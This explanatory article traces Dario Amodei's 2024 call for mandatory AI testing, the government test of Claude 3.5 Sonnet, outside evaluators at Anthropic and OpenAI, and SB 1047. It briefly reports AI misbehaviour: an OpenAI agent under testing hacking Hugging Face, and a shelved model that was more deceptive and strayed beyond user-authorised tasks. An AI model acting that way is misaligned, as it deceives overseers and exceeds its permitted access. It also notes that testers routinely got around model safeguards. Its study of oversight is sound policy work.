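# Dario Amodei's November 2024 call for mandatory AI testing

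## What Amodei said in San Francisco on 20 November 2024

On 20 November 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory safety testing of AI models during a panel discussion at a meeting of government AI experts in San Francisco. "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," he said in answer to a question, "but we also need to be really careful about how we do it." At the time, the US government tested new AI models before release only if the developer agreed. The day before Amodei spoke, it had published the results of one such test, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

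Amodei was a vice president at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until he left in 2021 to start Anthropic, a competitor that develops the Claude models. In *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, Hays (2024) put Anthropic's value at $19 billion and counted Amodei among the AI executives who warn openly about the risks of the technology they sell.

### The meeting

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models. According to TIME, Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at an AI safety summit in the UK, because both wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the newest models themselves. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency in the Commerce Department. According to an insider's account in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, its main purpose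 was to design and run the tests that went with voluntary commitments the Biden administration had already negotiated with AI companies.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after public release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before the public can use it. Under these agreements, testing was voluntary and a bad result had no legal consequence.

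Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced an international network of such institutes in May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul. Her department and the State Department convened its first meeting on 20 and 21 November at the Golden Gate Club in San Francisco's Presidio. NIST's announcement, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States chaired the network, and China was not a member.

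Raimondo had promised a "first get-down-to-work meeting", according to the Associated Press' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. The agenda had three technical topics, none of them legislation: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of large general-purpose models, and methods for assessing the risks of advanced systems. The members' joint mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the institutes as "technical organisations".

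Besides the network's government scientists, the hosts had invited AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from other governments. IBM, Apple and Salesforce had people there, according to Axios' *AI's global safety dance*, but Amodei was the most prominent technology executive to speak.

Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, and his platform promised to repeal President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He had not said what he would do with the safety institute, and his transition team did not answer when O'Brien and Ortutay asked for their article *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (2024). The newsletter Transformer had pointed out that the order does not mention the institute, so repeal alone might have left it in place. Speakers in the opening session barely mentioned the subject, and the organisers played video messages from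 Democratic and Republican members of Congress to show that the work had bipartisan support.

The outlook for a testing law was poor for other reasons too. At the end of September, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required some testing of the largest models. O'Brien and Ortutay reported that industry groups backed by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were mostly pleased with the Commerce Department's approach because it focused on voluntary standards. When Amodei called for mandatory testing, the event's hosts had two months left in office.

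### The wording

Four news reports cover the remark. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) has the fullest version, which is quoted above. The San Francisco Chronicle's shorter version, available in a Government Technology reprint titled *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*, quotes Amodei as saying "We absolutely have to make testing mandatory," and then, "But we have to be really careful about how we do it." TIME quotes only the second half, with the same wording as Bloomberg. Miller (2024), in *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, paraphrases the call and adds a date to it.

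Bloomberg's wording is more likely to be verbatim. Two newsrooms give the same words for the second half of the quotation, and reporters working from notes are more likely to leave out a spoken "I think" or "also" than to add one. Nobody appears to have published a recording or transcript of the panel, and Reuters does not seem to have reported the remark, so the quotation can't be checked against a more reliable source.

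The two versions mean much the same thing, but the reporters characterize Amodei's position differently. The Chronicle writes that he "conceded" the point, which suggests reluctance, while TIME describes "unequivocal support". TIME's description fits the rest of the coverage better, since Amodei probably wouldn't have gone on to set a deadline if he had been reluctant.

None of the four reports includes the question he was answering, so it is a little unclear what he meant by "the testing". He may have meant the kind of test that the institutes had just run on Claude, or safety testing in general. The details that the requirement should cover Anthropic as well as its rivals, and that the testing should happen before release, come from Bloomberg's paraphrase and not from any quotation. He may well have said both, but the second in particular affects what kind of law he was asking for, and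 it rests on one reporter's summary.

Amodei also spoke that Wednesday at Cerebral Valley, a commercial AI conference, where he said that people laugh today when chatbots say something unpredictable. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) mistakenly says he told the institutes this at their meeting. Jackson's source was a Fortune article by Hays, who heard the remark at Cerebral Valley.

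### The argument

Amodei's argument started from the rules that AI companies had written for themselves. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sets out the tests and protections its models need as they grow more capable, and OpenAI has a similar preparedness framework. Anthropic published its policy first, and Amodei has since said that the company meant to set an example for others, according to Fortune (2025). By November 2024 several large companies had adopted such guidelines, but Amodei told the panel that more explicit requirements were still needed.

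His reason was that "there's nothing to really verify or ensure the companies are really following those plans," as Bloomberg quotes him. He added, "They just said they will." He acknowledged that public attention and employees' concern for safety create some pressure, but said, "I do ultimately think it won't be enough."

Amodei believed that AI systems able to outperform the smartest humans could arrive as soon as 2026. Bloomberg and TIME both give this as background to his thinking, so it is unclear whether he repeated it on stage. Miller reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing within the next year or year and a half, which means between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. On his forecast, the rules would come into force at about the time the systems that worried him might first appear.

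Amodei's complaint, as reported, was only that nobody verifies whether companies keep to their own policies. A law could address that without a government test, by requiring each company to publish its policy, follow it, and let an outside auditor check. Compulsory testing by a government institute would go further, because it would also deal with a company that faithfully follows a policy that is too weak. Amodei's conclusion that "the testing" must be mandatory sounds more like a call for government testing, but the quoted words are compatible with either approach.

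Amodei acknowledged that such a law would be hard to write. Requirements would have to stay "flexible", he said, because the technology changes so quickly. Miller adds that Amodei described the dangers the rules should address as still largely hypothetical. "At the best of time, the legislative process is imperfect," he said, and in Bloomberg's report he speaks of "a very difficult socio-political problem". He wanted legislators to act within about eighteen months, against harms that had not yet happened, with a law that would not be outdated by the time it took effect. A flexible statute usually leaves the details to an agency, and the only obvious American candidate was an institute that had no regulatory powers and whose future was uncertain.

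According to TIME, Amodei cited loss of control over AI systems as a serious concern, along with the use of more capable future models for bioterrorism or to undermine cybersecurity. The Chronicle reported in Government Technology that he was also worried about autocratic governments running huge misinformation campaigns and about the growing autonomy of the programs that companies like his were building. He placed most of these harms in the future. Amodei said at Cerebral Valley the same day that current models "are not smart enough… not autonomous enough" to pose much serious risk, Hays reported. He stressed to the institutes how quickly that could change: "We need to start acting now to mitigate these risks."

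He also told the meeting that safety and commercial progress need not conflict. He argued that spending on safety often improves the technology too, and gave the example of research into making AI models more explainable, which he said had also made them more effective. Axios reports that Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". The argument is consistent with his call for mandatory testing if only some safety work is profitable, since companies should need no law to make them do work that profits them. Explainability research can pay for itself in better models, but a test that might delay a launch puts the company that runs it at a disadvantage, especially if its competitors skip theirs. The coverage does not show Amodei drawing this distinction.

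### What he left open

The reports include no statement by Amodei on which models a testing law should cover. The words "powerful" and "advanced" are the reporters', and a developer could not tell from either whether its next model would fall under the rule. The reports also include no statement by him on who would do the testing. The law could require developers to test their own models, or it could assign the testing to a government institute or independent firms. His complaint about unverified promises is a reason not to leave everything to the developer, but it does not favor either of the other two options.

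Amodei did not say what standard a model would have to meet, or what would happen if it fell short. The second omission matters most for what "mandatory" means. A law could require a company only to test a model and report the result, or it could also forbid the release of a model that fails. Bloomberg's paraphrase, that tests should ensure the technology is safe for the public before release, is closer to the second kind of law, but the quotations don't settle the question. A short answer on a panel can't fairly be expected to cover all this, though anyone who cites it in support of a particular bill is adding details he did not give.

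### Raimondo's speech

Raimondo gave the keynote address at the same event and went further on the release of AI systems than Amodei did in his quoted words. *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, her prepared text, states that governments need to know that AI systems are safe, and that "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." The Chronicle reported that she said "you" instead of "we" when she delivered the line, which makes it less clear who would do the certifying, but both versions make certification a condition for release.

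She proposed no law to enforce it. The US institute, she said, "is not a regulator", and her text describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary pre-deployment testing. She presented that work as a way to avoid "overly burdensome regulation from government". Taken literally, her position was that uncertified models should stay off the market and that her department could not keep them off. Amodei wanted the testing to be legally required, but he did not say in any published quotation that a failed test should stop a release.

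### Reactions that week

The remark drew little response. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave it one sentence in *AI #91*, his long weekly digest of AI news, writing that Amodei "explicitly comes out in favor" of mandatory testing before release, with "his usual caveats". Transformer printed the quotation without comment. The technology industry association TechNet praised the meeting in general terms but did not mention Amodei or mandatory testing.

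The clearest endorsement came on 26 November, in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The advocacy group quoted Amodei's point about unverified promises and agreed that a need for flexible rules was no reason to leave developers "entirely to their own devices". It asked Congress and the incoming administration to keep supporting the US AI Safety Institute, a more modest request than his.

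## The government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the limits of voluntary testing

### What the August 2024 agreements required

The arrangement Amodei wanted to replace was less than three months old when he spoke. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that the US AI Safety Institute had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it described as the first of their kind. Each memorandum provided for access to new models and joint research on measuring and reducing their risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

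As NIST described them, the agreements did not require a company to follow those suggestions or to delay a model's release until the institute had finished testing it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the companies signed amid growing pressure for regulation. The agreements were a mild alternative for developers.

### How the institutes ran the test

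Before Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, the American and British institutes had access to a pre-release version for a limited period. Each ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and interpreting the results.

The two institutes, called US AISI and UK AISI in their technical report, followed the same four steps. Staff first ran preliminary tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and checked the results for technical problems that might be limiting the model's performance. They then adjusted the instructions and the software environment to fix those problems. Next they ran the full set of tests. Finally, they reviewed the results, corrected a few more bugs and wrote up their findings. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

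The practice runs matter because a faulty test can make a capable model look harmless. The British institute found that a software tool it had given the model kept timing out, and the model's scores rose after staff fixed this and another fault. The institutes warned that users with more time would probably find more ways to improve the model's performance.

The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. In many of them the model worked as an agent. It proposed an action, the testing software carried it out in a sealed virtual computer, and the model saw the result before choosing its next step. The institutes compared the model with three that were already public, the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a public model can already do something dangerous, a new model with the same ability adds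 less risk.

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the summary US AISI and UK AISI published on 19 November, gives most of the main scores. The technical report adds the figure for the easier British cyber tasks.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: 29 cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% |
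| UK: 14 cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| US: 9 machine-learning engineering tasks | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

The US institute tested the model on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did worse than human experts in three of five categories, about as well at reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences, where it could use software tools. The British institute did not publish its biology findings. Each institute found that users could routinely get around the safeguards it tested, which was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

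### Thirteen challenges against fourteen

Most of the differences in the table are small and may mean little. In the American cyber test, for example, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). The challenges came from professional-level hacking competitions, in which contestants prove success by finding a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as solving it.

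The institutes' formula for the standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Here each score is 1 or 0. With 13 successes in 40 tasks, the standard deviation is √(0.325 × 0.675), or about 0.47. Dividing by √40 gives a standard error of about 7.4 percentage points, roughly three times the gap between the two models.

That figure mainly reflects how the score might have changed with a different set of 40 challenges. Since all the models attempted the same ones, it probably overstates the doubt about which did better. Still, the gap is only one challenge, which a model can gain through a single lucky attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved one of its thirteen in only two attempts out of ten. Averaged over all attempts, the order reverses, with the upgraded Sonnet succeeding 26.5% of the time and the best reference model 25.8%. The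 institutes concluded that any difference was "smaller than measurement error". The British result for apprentice-level tasks also depends on a single task, since 36% and 29% of 14 tasks are five and four.

If a law had banned the release of any model better at hacking than those already on the market, the decision on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have depended on whether the regulator counted the best of ten attempts or the average.

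### A test without a pass mark

In a disclaimer, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model is "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and said that judging the model's risks would require considering many factors they had not examined. The biology questions, for instance, did not test knowledge of biological weapons.

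Amodei's remark can be read as a call to make this kind of test compulsory. If the law had required it in October 2024, Anthropic would have handed over the same model, the institutes could have written the same report, and the company could still have released the model on the same day. The law would have affected developers that had signed no agreement, but it could not have settled whether any model was fit for release without a pass mark and someone with the power to apply it. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal later tried to supply both. Raimondo's statement that a system that cannot be certified should not be released had the same gap, since her own institute had just declined to certify one.

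Choosing the pass mark would have been difficult. The upgraded Sonnet would have failed even a modest-sounding rule that safeguards must withstand known attacks. Judging by the earlier research the institutes mentioned, other companies' models would have failed it too. A rule lenient enough for all of them to pass would not have protected anyone.

The test also did little to address the problem Amodei described on the panel, that nobody checks whether companies follow their own safety plans. The institutes measured what the model could do but did not audit whether Anthropic had followed its responsible scaling policy, which would have required examining the company's decisions and security as well as its model.

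### How the institute and the policy changed

Amodei claimed that nobody verifies companies' voluntary promises, and that pressure from the public and from employees would not be enough to make companies keep them. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence for and against both claims.

The government changed its side of the arrangement first. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main government contact for testing, emphasizing national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and kept its agreements with developers voluntary. When Amodei spoke, it was unclear whether the institute would survive the change of administration. It did, but a cabinet secretary was able to redefine its job without a vote in Congress.

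Anthropic also changed its own promises. Earlier versions of its responsible scaling policy committed the company to stop training or deploying more capable models if its protections were not ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer committed the company to stopping regardless of what competitors did, but it introduced regular public Risk Reports, some of them reviewed by outsiders. Another revision took effect in July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the rules on redaction and review.

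Some of these changes may be improvements, and the Risk Reports gave outsiders something concrete to check. But Anthropic broke no rule by dropping its promise to stop, because it could rewrite its own policy. An auditor can only check a company against the version in force. This example from Amodei's own company supports his view that voluntary policies are insufficient.

### What METR found at Anthropic

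METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of the Risk Reports. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

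The August report raised a harder question about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's policy treats too much acceleration as a warning sign because new abilities could then arrive faster than the company can prepare for them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the July version of the threshold, which Anthropic crosses when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is a plausible cause.

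In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but put the effect at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, concludes that the public report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

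The difference between 1.97 and 2 is no more meaningful than the difference between 13 challenges and 14. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether the company was above or below the threshold. The more serious problem is that Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than it gave METR.

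Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November, the company said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It may be relevant that US law punishes misleading statements in securities filings, whereas Anthropic produced its August report under its own policy.

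The episode weakens Amodei's first claim as a description of 2026. Without a testing law, an outside body checked a company's account of itself, questioned part of it and published its doubts. But outsiders cannot fully check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. Even so, the public has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

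### The terms of access

Those terms improved during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions. The researchers relied only on the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

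Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment the month before, and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR staff had moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company had given up its veto over their conclusions. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

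A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work with the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project without "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it. It can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

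Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project that places six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the project, and that other researchers warned the limits might prevent a definitive finding.

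Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them. He also pointed out that they fall short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. If Mowshowitz is right, this is close to the situation Amodei described in 2024, where a company said it would do something and outsiders could not make it follow through.

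Still, these evaluators can see much more than the government institutes saw in 2024, and see it earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before launch misses some of the worst risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Apollo's example is a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A compulsory test just before public release, which Amodei called for according to Bloomberg's paraphrase, would have come too late to prevent it.

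### The model OpenAI did not release

The best evidence against Amodei's second claim comes from OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). On 18 August, it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (X-Risk Daily, 21 August 2026). In late September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying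 within the tasks that users had authorized.

No law required OpenAI to run those tests or act on them, and holding back a finished model is expensive. OpenAI applied a pass mark, which the government institutes had declined to do in 2024, and its model failed. Voluntary pressure was apparently enough in this case, although Amodei had doubted that it would be.

The circumstances limit how far this case generalizes. OpenAI acted two months after the Hugging Face incident, when it was under unusual scrutiny, and it might have decided differently under less pressure. It also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so the same model would have passed if OpenAI had set a lower standard. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI stopped it. If a company's tests went equally badly and it released the model anyway, outsiders might never find out, so one known success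 can't show how often voluntary testing works.

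## SB 1047 and Anthropic's positions on testing laws, 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic was asking for legally required tests more than a year before Amodei spoke in San Francisco. In June 2023 it advised the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, on how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* summarizes the advice, which included requiring outside red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) before release. Anthropic wanted the government to fund better tests first, then set a threshold of acceptable risk, and only then require developers to measure every model against it. Under this proposal, a model that exceeded the threshold without adequate safeguards could not be released.

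### The Senate testimony and the March 2024 paper

The next month Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee much the same. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he wrote that new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. Seven companies, including his own, had just promised the White House to do some testing voluntarily. He said a law could go further by requiring all models to be tested and to pass before deployment. He suggested that NIST be in charge, and he accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, which "may be a necessary outcome". In his spoken testimony, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he said models would have to pass "before they can be released to the public at all".

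This demand is stronger than anything the press quoted from him in November 2024, because it covers what happens to a model that fails. But Amodei warned the senators that the science of testing AI was at a very early stage, and that developers could not easily learn everything a model might do without releasing it widely. He wanted the government to fund research on measurement to make the tests meaningful.

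Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) devotes much more space to that doubt. The company expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing before wide deployment. It did not think anyone yet knew what the standards should be, and proposed practice runs to find out.

The regime it sketched had two stages. Developers would first run fast, automated tests for many risks. These tests would lean toward false alarms, since no later test would catch a danger they missed. If they found a possible problem, a slower test would follow, probably with human experts trying to draw out the dangerous ability. Most models would pass the first stage and need no further testing. Government agencies might run the tests that involve classified knowledge, such as those for biological weapons, while private firms could run others, much as accountants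 audit company books.

Anthropic wanted the law to require only a small set of these tests, in areas where companies had poor incentives to police themselves. It wanted to keep the set small because regulations are hard to remove once passed, and because a test that is accurate but expensive favors companies as rich as Anthropic. As of spring 2024, the company still favored mandatory testing but thought it was some years away.

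### What SB 1047 required

California's legislature was already working on SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set out duties for each stage of a model's life.

Before training, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure, and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.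 The developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From January 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was complying.

SB 1047 would have made testing mandatory and release conditional on the results, but developers would have run the tests and judged the results themselves. The bill set no passing score and did not require a government institute to examine the model. If the state sued, a court would have considered whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", based on the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The institutes that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had no pass mark to apply. The reasonable-care standard would have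 made one unnecessary, but developers could not have been sure in advance that they had done enough.

For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

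In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it created no licensing regime.

### Anthropic's two letters

The version before the Assembly in July 2024 was stricter than the final text. It required developers' tests to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on how to meet that standard, and the state could have sought large penalties before any harm occurred. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill in that form. It promised support if legislators made all the changes it listed.

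The main change would replace what Anthropic called "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Each large developer would still have to publish a safety plan, but the state would have no say over its contents. Officials could step in if a company had no plan, failed to implement its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a weakness in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

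Anthropic also wanted the proposed Frontier Model Division removed from the bill. It asked for narrower whistleblower protections, fifteen days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents, and lower expectations for developers to describe their tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them. It proposed deleting two sections on cloud computing, one on uniform pricing and one requiring providers to check the identity of large customers.

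With those amendments, the law would have required a company to run only the tests it had promised in its plan, so a company whose plan contained hardly any would have complied until something went wrong. This was much weaker than what Amodei had told senators, that models should have to pass tests before release. Anthropic's letter cites his testimony only for its forecast of catastrophic risks.

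The company explained this by pointing to what it had learned since the testimony. It had adopted its responsible scaling policy in September 2023 and found "many ambiguities" when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It argued that if it had trouble following rules it had written itself, a new agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse. This argument is convenient for a company facing regulation, but not obviously wrong. Anthropic's proposal also left it exposed to lawsuits over disasters its customers caused, which a company interested only in lighter rules would have had little reason to offer.

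Legislators accepted some of the changes Anthropic had requested to SB 1047. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the section on uniform pricing, narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and made the quality of a company's plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They kept the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline, the broad whistleblower protections and the yearly audit, and gave a state agency the power to set binding rules for auditors.

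Amodei signed the second letter himself, on 21 August. In it, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Anthropic gave arguments on both sides and did not ask him to sign the bill. The benefit Amodei put first was the requirement to have a safety plan and be honest about it. He wrote that nothing at the time prevented companies from misleading the public about their plans or test results, a complaint close to the one he made in San Francisco three months later. His remaining worries were that the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a developer before any harm had happened, and that badly written audit rules might draw auditors' attention away from safety.

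He also said that stricter, more detailed requirements, like those for aircraft and cars, could make sense once best practices had settled. He thought this might take as little as two to three years, which would be between August 2026 and August 2027.

### The veto and the October post

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to deciding which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that a large model would face strict standards even when people used it for basic tasks. Anthropic had seen the size and cost threshold as an advantage because it spared smaller developers.

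Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences. But he insisted that any law rest on empirical evidence, and cited the US AI Safety Institute's work as a source of such evidence. This is somewhat circular, because compulsory testing is one of the better ways to get it.

At the end of October, three weeks before the San Francisco meeting, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* set out what the company wanted instead and urged governments to act within eighteen months. Companies would have to publish a policy like Anthropic's, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and there should be "some mechanism to verify the accuracy" of what they published. Anthropic recognized that a company could meet these requirements with a weak policy, so it also wanted incentives for strong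 ones. It was unsure which incentives would work best, but regulators might, for example, specify the dangers a policy must address or the standards it must meet. On SB 1047, the company wrote that it had been "positive about it overall".

The post helps clarify what Amodei meant by "the testing", which press reports of his remark leave unclear. Both the post and the remark include the complaint that nobody can verify whether companies follow their policies, and both favor flexible rules. The eighteen months in the post also match the outer limit of the deadline that Miller reported. Amodei was probably summarizing company policy. If so, he meant that companies should have to evaluate their models, publish the results and let someone check them. This would be a form of mandatory testing without a government exam or a pass mark. It would also explain how he could call for mandatory testing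 within eighteen months when he had told Newsom in August that prescriptive rules were at least two years off. However, Bloomberg's paraphrase suggests something stricter.

### Disclosure laws in 2025 and early 2026

Anthropic raised compulsory testing again in March 2025, when it told the White House that developers like itself "should be required" to test AI systems for critical national security risks if there was evidence that the systems posed them (Anthropic, 2025). The government first needed to be able to produce and weigh that evidence, so the company asked the new administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and give federal testers secure computing facilities. In the same submission, Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It asked for no immediate mandate, so it evidently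 did not think the condition for compulsory testing had been met yet.

Later that month, a working group that Newsom had set up published a draft report on frontier AI. In its response, Anthropic noted that companies did not have to adopt a safety policy or document their tests publicly, and that some therefore did not. It thought governments could fix this in a "light-touch way".

In June 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed to block states from regulating AI for ten years, Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025), he called instead for a federal transparency standard that would require disclosure, so that the public could see emerging risks.

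A month later Anthropic published a proposal for such a standard, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their tests and the results. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

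The proposal was weaker than the October post on verification, which Amodei had stressed in San Francisco. The post had called for a mechanism to verify companies' statements, but under the proposal each developer would certify its own compliance. Lying would become illegal, which would give whistleblowers legal protection and allow the state to prosecute, but no outsider would routinely check the certifications.

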